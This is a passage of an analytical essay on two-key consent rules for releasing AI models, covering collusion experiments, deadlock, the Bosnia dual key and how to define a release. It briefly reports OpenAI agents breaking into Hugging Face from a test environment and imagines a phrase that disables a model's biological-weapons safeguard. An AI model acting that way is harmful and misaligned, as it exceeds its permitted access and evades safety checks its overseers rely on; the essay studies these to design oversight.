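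Communication may explain the difference. Bühren and colleagues let group members talk, whereas the paired bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared the two conditions in a student project with 177 people, who played for snacks instead of money. Without communication, each official accepted 50% of the bribes offered and both accepted 25%, as expected if they decided independently. When officials could chat for 30 seconds, each accepted 52%, but both accepted 41%. The chat raised the correlation between their decisions from zero to nearly 0.6. The project is weak evidence by itself, but Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption*, also found in two experiments that talking increased joint dishonesty, even when the conversation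 was casual and unrelated to the task.

Key holders still need to talk, but if they file written views first, later reviewers can see who changed their mind. A committee member who switches from refusal to approval because of a new test result has a good explanation, but one who does so repeatedly without new evidence looks like the officials who gave way in Munich.

### Lying together for equal pay

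Shared financial interests can lead people to lie even when they don't talk to each other. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes an experiment in Germany in which pairs of people rolled dice in private for 20 rounds. The first player rolled and reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros, and nothing otherwise. Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time.

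Reported matches fell to 41.5% when the second player received 1 euro whatever the numbers were, and so had nothing to gain from a match. Fixing the first player's pay had nearly the same effect, even though the second player decided whether the numbers matched. A repeat in the United Kingdom also found fewer reported matches when the second player's pay was fixed, and doubling the stakes made no significant difference.

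That is a good reason to pay committee members a fixed fee and bar them from owning the company's shares. But a fixed fee would not be enough, because players whose pay was fixed still lied to benefit their partners. A committee member with no shares might also lie to benefit a chief executive whose company they admire.

Joint dishonesty also tends to grow. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people, and found that people lied more when their partners lied and in later rounds. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) concluded that a leader and a subordinate who cheat together come to trust each other more. If key holders respond the same way, trading favors over one release could make the next trade easier.

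### What the games can show about directors

The games show how a second approval can fail, but not how often it would fail among directors. Directors sign under their own names, and their mistakes could kill people. In Schikora's game, a corrupt favor cost outsiders 1.20 euros and nobody faced a trial, though the 4 units an official spent could represent the risk of punishment.

Some of these differences suggest that directors would collude less than students. Leib and colleagues found less joint dishonesty in field studies than in laboratories, among older people, and where lying harmed third parties. But they also found more when the financial incentives were higher, and a director with shares could gain millions from a launch. Doubling the payoffs had no clear effect in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, however, and we can't infer from student experiments how much stakes in the millions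 would change lying.

Another difference makes collusion easier for directors. A player who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 knows that the report is false, but key holders usually have mixed evidence and can persuade themselves that a release is acceptable without lying.

### Making a forbidden release unprofitable

Suppose each key holder gains 10 from a forbidden release. If *d* is the chance of getting caught, the penalty *F* makes the release unprofitable when

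$$F > \frac{10}{d}$$

To deter collusion for a gain of 10, the penalty must exceed 200 if the chance of detection is 5%, or 40 if it is 25%. This assumes that key holders care only about the average outcome and keep the gain even if caught. If they have to give it back when caught, the thresholds fall to 190 and 30.

Either key holder can stop the release by refusing, so deterring the one who gains less is enough. If the chief executive gains 18 and the committee, paid a fixed fee, gains only 2, a penalty above 40 deters the committee even with a 5% chance of detection. But the chief executive could pass 8 to the committee, leaving each with 10 and raising the required penalty back to 200. Fixed fees therefore work best when the company also has to disclose grants, jobs and other benefits that could serve as side payments.

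Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for raising the chance of detection. Directors may not have enough to lose for a larger penalty to deter them, and investigators will sometimes mistake an honest error for collusion. If they made that mistake after 1 in 100 honest approvals, an honest key holder would face an average penalty of 2 per approval when the penalty is 200, compared with 0.4 when it is 40. The larger penalty would therefore give honest key holders more reason to refuse safe models.

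Who is punished also matters. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual* describes experiments in which the risk of punishment reduced cheating, and punishing the whole group worked better than punishing only the cheater. A rule could penalize both key holders if either knowingly concealed a danger. But an honest key holder who discovered the concealment after signing would then have a reason to keep quiet.

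Exempting the first person to confess from the penalty would remove that reason. Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their part in the wrongdoing. Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, is more cautious and lists leniency among six examples of anti-corruption measures that can be costly, ineffective or counterproductive. A colluding chief executive could, for instance, threaten to confess first unless the committee kept signing.

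### Auditors and staff

An outside auditor makes collusion more likely to be detected. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, the White House accord also calls for an auditor, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has a say over outside reviewers. An audit after a launch can't prevent that release, but it can deter key holders who expect someone to read the file. The auditor would need to see the key holders' original views and the tests the committee chose not to order, because an agreement not to look for problems leaves few other traces.

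Audits take staff time, and auditors who see unreleased models and unfixed security flaws create another way for secrets to leak. An audit that has to finish before launch also delays the release. An auditor whom management hires and can replace has a reason to stay quiet, like Tirole's supervisor. It would be better for an outside authority to choose the auditor, even if the company paid.

Employees can check both key holders at once. The people who ran the tests know before the launch whether the Safeguards Report left out a bad result. If ten employees know about a concealed result and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If each report had an independent 50% chance of leading to a penalty, the chance of punishment would be about 22%, and a penalty above 45 would deter a key holder who gains 10.

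Bribery experiments include similar obstacles to reporting. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), a monitor has to pay to report a bribe, and the report has only a 50% chance of getting the briber fined. In *Do bystanders react to bribery?* (Guerra and Zhuravleva, 2021), bystanders could pay to punish bribery, and on average they did nothing nearly half the time. An employee who could lose a career by reporting risks much more than these bystanders did.

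Employees aren't fully independent either. Many own shares, so they gain from the same launch as the key holders. They also take cues from one another, so if nobody on a team speaks up, a member with doubts may conclude that nothing is wrong. If all ten employees always made the same choice, the chance of a report would fall from 40% to 5%.

Reports of suspected collusion have to reach someone who isn't suspected of taking part. A hotline run by the chief executive's staff, or one that sends every complaint to the safety committee, would deliver complaints to the people accused. OpenAI could send reports to an outside auditor or the California Attorney General, and bar managers from punishing anyone who used the channel. This would probably lead to some mistaken accusations and leaks, and people might write less frankly about a model's problems if they expected an investigator to read their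 messages. Allowing reports only to recipients who must keep technical details secret would make leaks less likely.

### Published reasons, a third key and rotation

Published reasons let outsiders challenge a decision. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies regulators who may side with the industry they oversee. Public hearings give advocacy groups a chance to change a proposed rule before it takes effect. If an AI company published the key holders' reasons a week before a launch, outside researchers could look for missing tests or weak arguments.

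That would delay every launch by a week and could reveal security flaws to attackers. The company could publish a shorter version and give the full one to a regulator, but the public would have less to check. Key holders might also learn to write reasons that sound careful but commit them to nothing. Requiring them to name the strongest evidence against release, and any test they decided to skip, would make such vague reasons harder to write.

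A third key adds another person whom the first two would have to win over. This helps most if the third key holder has separate evidence and doesn't gain from the launch. It helps less against a shared financial interest, because a higher share price benefits every key holder who owns shares. Even splitting the bribe between two officials had only a small effect in Munich.

The extra key would also block more safe models. In the earlier example of 100 models, a third honest approver with the same error rates would reduce unsafe releases from 0.4 to 0.08 and safe releases from 72.9 to 65.6. It would hold back about 23 safe models for each unsafe one it stopped, compared with about five for the second key. That is a lot to give up unless collusion is a serious risk, and an auditor without a vote could provide much of the same deterrence.

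Rotating committee members, as banks rotate staff, gives them less time to exchange favors, but it does little to prevent agreements that people can reach quickly. Horten's officials got new partners every round, and half a minute of chat was still enough for them to align their decisions.

Rotation also reduces the committee's expertise. A member might need a year to learn which of the company's tests to distrust, and could leave soon afterwards. The chief executive would stay, and each newcomer would depend on management's explanations more than an experienced member would. Fixed, staggered terms would help by keeping some experienced members on the committee, provided that management didn't choose the replacements.

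## Deadlock between chief executive and committee

The chief executive and the safety committee will sometimes disagree in good faith, and the model then stays unreleased unless the rule includes a way to resolve the disagreement. A tied committee vote has the same effect, because the committee consents only by majority.

### The status quo wins

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Under a two-key rule, the chief executive and the committee are both veto players, so when they disagree, things stay as they are. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart. A company that makes its committee more independent of management should therefore expect more deadlocks.

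If the chief executive and the committee deadlock before a release, nobody outside the company gets the model. This is usually safe, because the company can release the model later and mostly loses only time. But an unreleased model can still do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment, without anyone releasing them. Customers also keep using the old model in the meantime, and it may have weaker safeguards than the new one.

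After a release, a deadlock leaves the model in use. Suppose customers discover a phrase that switches off its protection against biological weapons requests. Engineers write a filter to block the phrase, but the filter counts as a change to the model and needs both consents. The committee wants two more days of tests, and the model stays in use without the filter until they are done. If withdrawing the model also takes both consents, a chief executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated can keep it on sale by refusing, even when the committee wants it withdrawn.

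*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common view among political scientists that governments with more veto players keep their commitments better but adapt less well to events. A company needs to keep its commitments when it decides whether to release a new model, and to adapt when it has to repair one. It can't do both well by applying the same consent rule to every change.

### The power to propose

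The chief executive chooses what to propose, and the committee approves or rejects it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this kind of power as one party making a proposal and voters choosing between it and a fixed fallback.

In a simple example, a school board wants the largest budget it can get, and the deciding voter would ideally spend 100. If the proposal fails, the budget falls to 60. A voter who dislikes overspending and underspending equally will accept up to 140, because 140 and 60 are equally far from 100. If the budget would instead fall to zero, the same voter will accept up to 200. A proposer can therefore get more when the fallback is worse for the deciding voter.

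A chief executive can use this power too. Suppose the committee wants four weeks of extra safety work on a model but would accept two weeks rather than no release. If the chief executive could make one final offer, it would be two weeks, and the committee would agree. The chief executive can also make refusal harder, for example by including an urgent security fix for the old model in the new model's release. The committee then has to approve the release to get the fix. A company can prevent this by requiring separate proposals for the fix and the release.

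Rosenthal (2012) cautions in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Few chief executives can credibly commit to a single offer, since they can come back the next week with a better one.

Repeated offers can also help the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of offers, adapting each to what the previous vote left in place. Under fairly general conditions, the proposer gets the outcome she likes best, whatever the original fallback. The model concerns a legislature, so it applies better to a committee whose members want different things than to one that acts as a single body. But a staged launch gives the chief executive a similar opportunity. Once the committee has approved a preview for 1,000 customers, it may compare a launch to 10,000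 with the preview rather than with no release.

### What holding out costs

Suppose a release is worth 100 to the company today and loses 5 for every week of delay. The committee will consent if management first spends four weeks on a mitigation, such as strengthening a safeguard. If the chief executive agrees at once, the company gets 80. The chief executive could instead hold out and hope that the committee drops its demand.

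| Weeks the chief executive holds out | Value if the committee then gives in | Value if the chief executive then gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 |
| 1 | 95 | 75 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 85 | 65 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | 55 |

For the chief executive, holding out is better than conceding at once only if the committee gives in in less than four weeks. If the committee gives in at exactly four weeks, the company gets 80, the same as if the chief executive had conceded at once, but it releases the model without the mitigation.

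The chief executive doesn't know when the committee will give in, if ever. Let *p* be the chance that it does so in the next week. Waiting that week, and conceding if nothing changes, is better than conceding now when

$$95p + 75(1-p) > 80, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.25$$

The same threshold applies every week, because the weeks already lost can't be recovered. A chief executive who expected to win in three weeks may therefore still be arguing in the sixth, well past the point at which conceding at the start would have been better.

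The committee usually loses less by waiting, since its members don't answer for the company's revenue. If management knows the committee won't give in, *p* is close to zero and the chief executive should concede at once. This might explain why nobody contested the delays that OpenAI's committee has recorded. But members who care about what the model could do for its users, or who hear every day from frustrated staff, may give in sooner.

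A fixed review date takes away some of the reward for holding out. Suppose the committee may not reconsider an unchanged proposal until *r* weeks after refusing it, and there is a chance *s* that it will then give in. Holding out until that date pays when

$$s(100-5r) + (1-s)(80-5r) > 80, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{r}{4}$$

Holding out breaks even at a 25% chance of success if the review is one week away, and at 50% if it is two weeks away. If the review is four or more weeks away, holding out can't beat conceding. The company should therefore schedule the review no sooner than the mitigation could be finished. It should let management come back earlier with new evidence or the finished mitigation, so that an honest mistake by the committee can be corrected before the review date.

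If somebody else conducts the review and can order the release, *s* becomes the chance that the reviewer will side with the chief executive. If a friendly board would do so 90% of the time, the chief executive gains by holding out for any review date less than 3.6 weeks away. An early appeal to such a board therefore gives the chief executive a reason not to negotiate.

Management can often avoid most of the loss by starting the mitigation while it argues with the committee. If the work takes four weeks, the company gets at least 80 and may get more if the committee changes its mind. This doesn't work for every mitigation. Retraining the model, for example, would change what the two sides are arguing about, and the work may tie up engineers the company needs elsewhere.

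### The dual key over Bosnia

During the Bosnian war, refusing to act left people in danger. The UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas." The UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had aircraft. The *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) reconstructs how the two organizations used these forces. Kofi Annan, who issued the report, had run the UN's peacekeeping department for much of the war, so he was partly judging his own decisions.

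On August 9, 1993, NATO's governing council approved an arrangement that NATO and the UN called the dual key. According to the United Nations report, the UN Secretary-General had to authorize the first use of air power. After that, the UN's force commander and NATO's southern commander both had to agree to air strikes. As with the Thor missiles, either side could refuse without having to prove the other wrong.

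NATO and UN officials disagreed almost immediately about the purpose of the air strikes. NATO wanted to make Bosnian Serb forces lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried about retaliation against their peacekeepers, who would still be within range of Serb guns after NATO's pilots left.

The first request for air support came on March 12, 1994, after a Serb tank had shelled the town of Bihać. Approval took so long that no aircraft attacked. The system worked better in April, when NATO bombed Serb targets near Goražde on two successive days and the shelling stopped each time. Then the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage and shot down a NATO aircraft. After that, NATO also used its key to refuse, and its commander said he would approve no more attacks on small targets such as single tanks.

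In May 1995, General Rupert Smith, who commanded the peacekeepers in Bosnia, asked for air strikes after a mortar round killed eleven people in Sarajevo. Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's civilian representative, rejected the request. Later that month he authorized strikes on ammunition bunkers. The Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas, killing 71 people in Tuzla, and by capturing or trapping more than 400 UN personnel. Akashi then told Smith to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mission's mandate.

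### Six days at Srebrenica

Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on July 6, 1995. The Dutch battalion there asked for close air support, meaning air attacks to protect peacekeepers under fire. Its immediate headquarters in Tuzla agreed, but staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request because they didn't think it met the UN's strict criteria. They discouraged another request on July 8, and neither reached Zagreb, where the UN's key holders worked. When a UN official briefed the Security Council on July 10, he didn't mention these requests, and apparently nobody at UN headquarters in New York knew of them.

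On July 9, the UN warned the Serbs that it would call in aircraft if they attacked a new Dutch blocking position. Serb infantry advanced the next evening. NATO's aircraft were on standby, but the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, decided to wait until morning because they might hit friendly forces in the dark. The Dutch commander reportedly also thought air support would help little that night.

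On the morning of July 11, the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers expecting large air strikes, while their superiors waited to hear that the Serbs had resumed the attack. A new request may have been delayed by half an hour because someone had used the wrong form or a fax line was down. The aircraft, which had been in the air since six, flew back to Italy to refuel.

Yasushi Akashi, the UN envoy, approved close air support at Srebrenica at 12:17. By 14:07 a Serb flag was flying in the town. At about 14:40, two aircraft dropped two bombs. After the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees, the Dutch defense minister asked for a halt, and Akashi stopped the attack. By then, various UN officers had turned down at least three requests for air support, and perhaps five. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys.

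NATO decided on July 25 to defend Goražde with air strikes, and soon extended the decision to other safe areas. The UN kept the dual key, but the Secretary-General delegated the UN's half to Janvier, a soldier, despite Akashi's worry that strikes would become almost automatic. On August 28, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so Smith held the UN's key. He agreed to strikes that evening without consulting his superiors or the countries whose troops he commanded. NATO began a large bombing campaign on August 30.

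### What the dual key caused

Under the dual key, NATO aircraft could not strike unless the UN also consented. Participants at a conference in The Hague agreed that this "cumbersome" system had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). The UN was also more likely to refuse because its own people would suffer the retaliation for a strike.

At Srebrenica in July 1995, UN officers turned down the early requests for air power before anyone asked NATO to act. The result would probably have been the same if the UN had held the only key. NATO alone might have attacked earlier, though several NATO governments had soldiers on the ground and the Dutch government asked for the bombing to stop. David Harland, a UN official who worked on its Srebrenica report, blamed the UN's command structure. RFE/RL quotes him as seeing a "prima facie case" that the failure to use air power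 contributed very largely to the fall of the town.

A request had to pass through offices in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb before NATO could act on it, so one of the two "keys" required three approvals. If those three offices and NATO each independently approved a hypothetical 80% of justified requests, only 41% would get through. A safety committee would have the same weakness if its staff could turn away urgent requests without telling the members.

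Other causes had little to do with keys. The Dutch had about 150 fighting men against 2,000 Serbs with tanks and artillery, and no warning of the attack. Governments had sent far fewer troops than the UN had asked for. Annan also admits in his report that he and other senior officials were deeply reluctant to use air power. They thought it would draw the UN into the war, disrupt aid and provoke reprisals, and feared being unable to stop once they had started. The Serbs understood the fear of reprisals. Smith argued, in documents published by the National Security Archive, that they took hostages to prevent strikes.

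Several of these conditions had changed by the end of August. The UN had spent two months moving soldiers out of places where the Serbs could seize them, and it had heavy guns near Sarajevo. The massacre had also made governments more willing to use force. The decision clearly came faster because the key had gone to a commander who wanted to act, but the same officer might have hesitated in July, when hundreds of peacekeepers were exposed.

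### Three authorities in one weekend

A rule that requires several consents doesn't have to be slow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed US bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so depositors may lose money above the insured limit of $250,000. The law allows an exception if this would seriously endanger the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President.

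Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, with most of its deposits above the insurance limit. By Sunday evening, all three authorities had agreed to protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day. Depositors could withdraw their money on Monday.

As in Bosnia, a single refusal could have prevented action. But all three authorities expected to suffer if no one acted, because each would have had to deal with a wider run on the banks. They shared a Monday morning deadline, and their decision-makers were talking to each other directly. At Srebrenica, by contrast, the UN expected to suffer if it acted, the warnings stalled at junior headquarters, and the officers involved expected different kinds of air attack.

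The speed of the agreement doesn't prove it was right. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors cost $16.3 billion, which it charged to banks. Critics thought the rescue would encourage large depositors to be careless. A chief executive and committee who both fear missing a launch could agree just as quickly on a bad release. The weekend is a better model for an urgent fix, where both key holders have reason to fear doing nothing.

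### Which exits preserve consent

A company's rule can include several ways to resolve a deadlock. They differ in who can release the model if the committee still refuses.

| Exit | Who can release the model after a refusal | What remains of the committee's key |
|---|---|---|
| Timed second review | Both key holders, if the committee changes its mind | Consent |
| Mediation | Both key holders, if the committee changes its mind | Consent |
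| Full board decides | A majority of directors | Advice to the board |
| Outside arbiter decides | The arbiter | Advice to the arbiter |
| Removal of committee members | The chief executive and the new members | A power to delay |

A second review preserves the committee's power as long as a second refusal still blocks the release. It lets members correct a mistake without seeming to give in to pressure, especially if management has to bring something new.

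Mediation can help when the two sides disagree about facts or haven't explored the alternatives. A mediator might find that the committee objects to only one capability, which the company could switch off at launch. If the two sides disagree only because the committee puts more weight on a possible disaster, a mediator can do little. Each week of talks costs the company 5 in the example, and management may use the talks to wear the committee down.

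The most natural way for a company to break a deadlock is to appeal to the full board, but this is also the way most likely to make the rule meaningless. On a board of eleven with a five-member safety committee, which appears to be the size of the OpenAI Foundation's, the other six directors are a majority even if the whole committee refuses. Requiring eight votes to override the committee would protect a unanimous refusal, because at least two committee members would have to change sides, but it would not protect a three-to-two refusal, because the two dissenters could join the other six.

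An outside arbiter is more promising if neither side controls the appointment. In the earlier example of 100 models, the committee blocks 1.6 unsafe models and 8.1 safe ones that the chief executive has approved. Suppose an arbiter reviews these and, like each key holder, approves 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, with errors independent of theirs.

| What happens after the committee refuses | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
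|---|---|---|
| The refusal stands | 0.4 | 72.9 |
| An independent arbiter decides | 0.7 | 80.2 |
| The board always backs the chief executive | 2 | 81 |

The arbiter allows the release of nearly all the safe models that the committee blocked, along with about 0.3 more unsafe ones. This is worthwhile unless releasing an unsafe model does more than about 23 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, which may well be true of the most dangerous models. The real figures would also be less favorable, because the arbiter would see only the disputed models, which are probably the hardest to judge, and would often have the same evidence as the chief executive and the committee.

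Adding an arbiter also brings back the any-two-of-three scheme, so the choice of arbiter matters as much as the choice of committee. The arbiter would need technical staff and access to secret test results, and no established body does this work for AI companies. In one useful variation, each side would submit a complete release plan, and the arbiter would choose one or reject both. The committee could then propose terms of its own, and each side would have a reason to be moderate.

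Removing a key holder settles a deadlock by changing who decides. If the board can replace committee members during a dispute, a refusal lasts only until their replacements arrive. The board may still need to remove a member for misconduct. If new members could not vote on the disputed release for, say, three months, the board could do this without giving management a reason to seek the removal. Dismissing the chief executive also ends the dispute if the successor agrees with the committee, but it is a drastic step to take over a product delay.

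### Two to release, one to withdraw

The danger of leaving a bad model in use is the best argument for requiring two consents to release a model but only one to withdraw it. Chief executives can usually withdraw a model already, so the rule mainly gives the committee a new power.

Withdrawing a model is worthwhile when the expected harm from leaving it online exceeds the loss from taking it offline. Suppose a week offline loses 5 units of value, and a dangerous model would do 200 units of harm in that time. A key holder should then withdraw the model for a week if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5/200, or 2.5%. This rule would be worthwhile even if most withdrawals were false alarms. If the possible harm is only 10 units a week, the chance has to exceed 50%, which is a poor case for letting one key holder act alone. The power to act alone should therefore be limited to severe harms,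 and management should handle ordinary faults.

Withdrawing a model can itself do harm, for example if a hospital depends on it or a security team is using it to stop an attack. The committee could also threaten a withdrawal to get its way on something unrelated, such as its budget. A competitor that had captured the committee could take a successful product off the market.

When either key holder can stop an operation alone, outsiders can halt it by frightening one of them, as happened in Bosnia. On July 11, 1995, the Bosnian Serbs halted NATO's attack by threatening people for whom the UN was responsible. In August, Smith and his NATO counterpart agreed to continue the strikes until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so frightening the UN alone was no longer enough to stop them. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials could not stop the strikes. An AI company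 should still generally let either key holder shut down a model alone, because it will more often regret leaving a dangerous model running than taking a safe one offline. But it should expect threats and false reports aimed at whichever key holder is easier to alarm.

The rule also has to specify how a withdrawn model returns. If restoring it requires both key holders' consent, either one can cancel a release permanently by withdrawing the model and refusing to restore it. If the model returns automatically after a week, management can simply wait, even when the danger is real. A reasonable compromise would require the key holder who withdrew the model to give written evidence within a few days, and an arbiter to decide within two weeks whether it should stay offline. The model would remain offline until the decision, at a loss of about 10 in the example, and nobody could withdraw it again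 on the same evidence.

One key holder could approve an urgent fix alone if it only restricted the model, such as by adding a filter or removing a tool. The other would review it within days. If the reviewer rejected the fix, the model should go offline or return to an earlier version that both had approved and that didn't have the flaw. A change that added any new ability would still need both consents, even if management said it was urgent.

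None of this helps once the company has published the weights, so the committee can stop the harm from such a release only before it consents.

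## Writing a rule that binds

A safety committee can refuse consent to a release only if the company treats the launch as a release. Managers who would rather not ask for consent can call the launch a test, a preview or a new feature, and they may believe that description. A rule therefore has to define "release" before it can bind anyone, and the company then needs law and software to enforce the definition.

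### The review that a test in India skipped

OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a review of this kind through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the board reviewed models that crossed agreed capability thresholds "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment." The companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4.

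Microsoft nevertheless put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it, according to testimony in *Musk v. Altman* by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't think the model posed a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because the company would need safety processes that people reliably followed once the technology grew more powerful.

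Fortune (2023) found that users in India had apparently encountered the Bing chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that year that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models." That explains early sightings of the chatbot, but not which model was running two years later. Windows Central lists the test among the possible reasons for Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, since he had not shared the information, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

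"First release" is broad enough to cover a test on the public, so if Campbell is right, the wording of the rule was not the obvious weak point. But someone at Microsoft could have thought that a small trial in one country wasn't a release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defending this sort of testing in February 2023: "You have to get it out and test it with people." He had a point, because ordinary users find faults that laboratories miss. That is a reason for the key holders to approve such tests, but it doesn't justify exempting them from the rule.

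A second dispute concerns a model that earlier press accounts identify as GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (Exame, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who then ran the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

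Murati's testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competing AI company. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she wasn't simply an opponent with a grudge. Her testimony is better evidence that the two men gave different accounts than of why they did, since Altman might have misunderstood a lawyer.

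For someone drafting a rule, the procedure matters more than the motive. The chief executive apparently told the executive responsible for the technology about an exemption orally, and only a private inquiry exposed the discrepancy. If only the committee could exempt a launch, and only in writing, Murati could have asked to see the document.

### What counts as a release

A workable rule defines a release as any act, whatever it is called, that gives someone new access to a model, gives a model new access to the outside world, or loosens a protection that the key holders relied on when they consented.

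Limited previews count under this definition. They deserve a quicker review, though, because the company can withdraw them and few people are exposed. Each time the company widens a preview, it needs new consent, so Astra's staged release would have required two decisions. Outside assessors who test a model for the key holders need an exemption. Otherwise the committee would have to approve a model before getting the evidence needed to judge it.

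Publishing a model's weights should always require both key holders' consent, no matter how old the model is or how weak it seems. So should giving a copy to a partner or cloud provider, because the company then depends on the partner to take the model offline. In the India test, for example, OpenAI's own staff didn't have to launch anything. Contracts with partners therefore have to forbid any use before both key holders consent. Anthropic already makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for checking major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against its safety policy.

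New tools and permissions are easy to overlook because they don't change the model's weights. A model that could only answer questions in March may be able to run code and spend a customer's money by June. The key holders would have learned little about those new abilities from the test results they read in March.

Weakened safeguards are harder to police because engineers adjust safeguards all the time, often for good reasons. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to keep "calibrating" them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Most such changes are harmless, but small ones can add up to leave a model with much weaker safeguards.

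A consent can deal with this by setting a floor for how well the safeguards perform. For Astra, which refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, the key holders could require the live version to keep refusing at least 90% on the same tests and on fresh ones the engineers haven't seen. Without fresh tests, engineers might gradually tune the safeguards to pass the old ones. Engineers could adjust the safeguards freely as long as the refusal rate stayed at or above 90%, but would need new consent to go lower.

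Internal use is the most contentious case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule covering only launches would not have applied to the attack.

Companies' existing policies cover internal use unevenly. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company, while its Frontier Governance Framework, which is backed by legal penalties, largely covers external deployment. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover certain internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model may be in use throughout that period, so the policy requires disclosure but not prior consent.

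Requiring two consents for every training run would go too far, because the committee would become a second head of research and have little time left for launches. It would be better for the key holders to approve the conditions for a class of tests, such as isolation from the internet and monitoring that stays on, and to require separate consent for anything outside them. OpenAI did something similar on its own after the incident. It held back its larger reinforcement learning runs until it had set higher safety and security standards for the environment they ran in, and restarted one on August 28.

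Even with a good definition, requiring a vote on every change to a live model would swamp the committee. The key holders should be able to consent in advance to a described class of minor changes, as banks do with standing payment instructions. Managers may misclassify a significant change as minor, but random checks help catch this. If five significant changes are misclassified in a year and the committee examines a random 10% of the changes classified as minor, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one. Examining 30% raises the chance to 83%. These figures assume that examiners recognize any misclassified change they look at.

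The committee should also decide whether the rule applies in cases that no definition foresees, because otherwise management could set the rule's scope as it liked. Management should have to ask the committee whenever a reasonable person could think that the rule applies.

### Who can change the rule, and who can enforce it

A company can write the same sentence into six different kinds of document, with very different results.

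| Document | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Management, usually with the board's approval | Mainly the company itself; California can seek penalties if a developer breaks its published framework |
| Board resolution | The board, by another resolution | The board |
| Bylaw | Stockholders, and the board if the charter allows it | Stockholders, in court |
| Charter provision | The board and the stockholders together | Stockholders, in court |
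| Contract | The parties to it | The other party, in court |
| Undertaking to an attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | The attorney general, in court |

Most AI companies have chosen the weakest of these documents, the safety policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. A committee can place little reliance on a rule that management can propose to rewrite every month. Frequent revision is not a fault in itself, however, since a policy can also become outdated, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did.

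Although it is labeled voluntary, the July version, 3.4, gives outsiders a consent right while keeping Anthropic's two executive signers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. In that one case the Trust holds something like a key, though it approves a report issued every three to six months rather than a particular launch.

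The weakness is in the amendment clause, which only requires the board to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The board could therefore abolish the Trust's right of approval without the Trust's approval. Anyone whose approval a rule requires should also have to approve changes to that rule.

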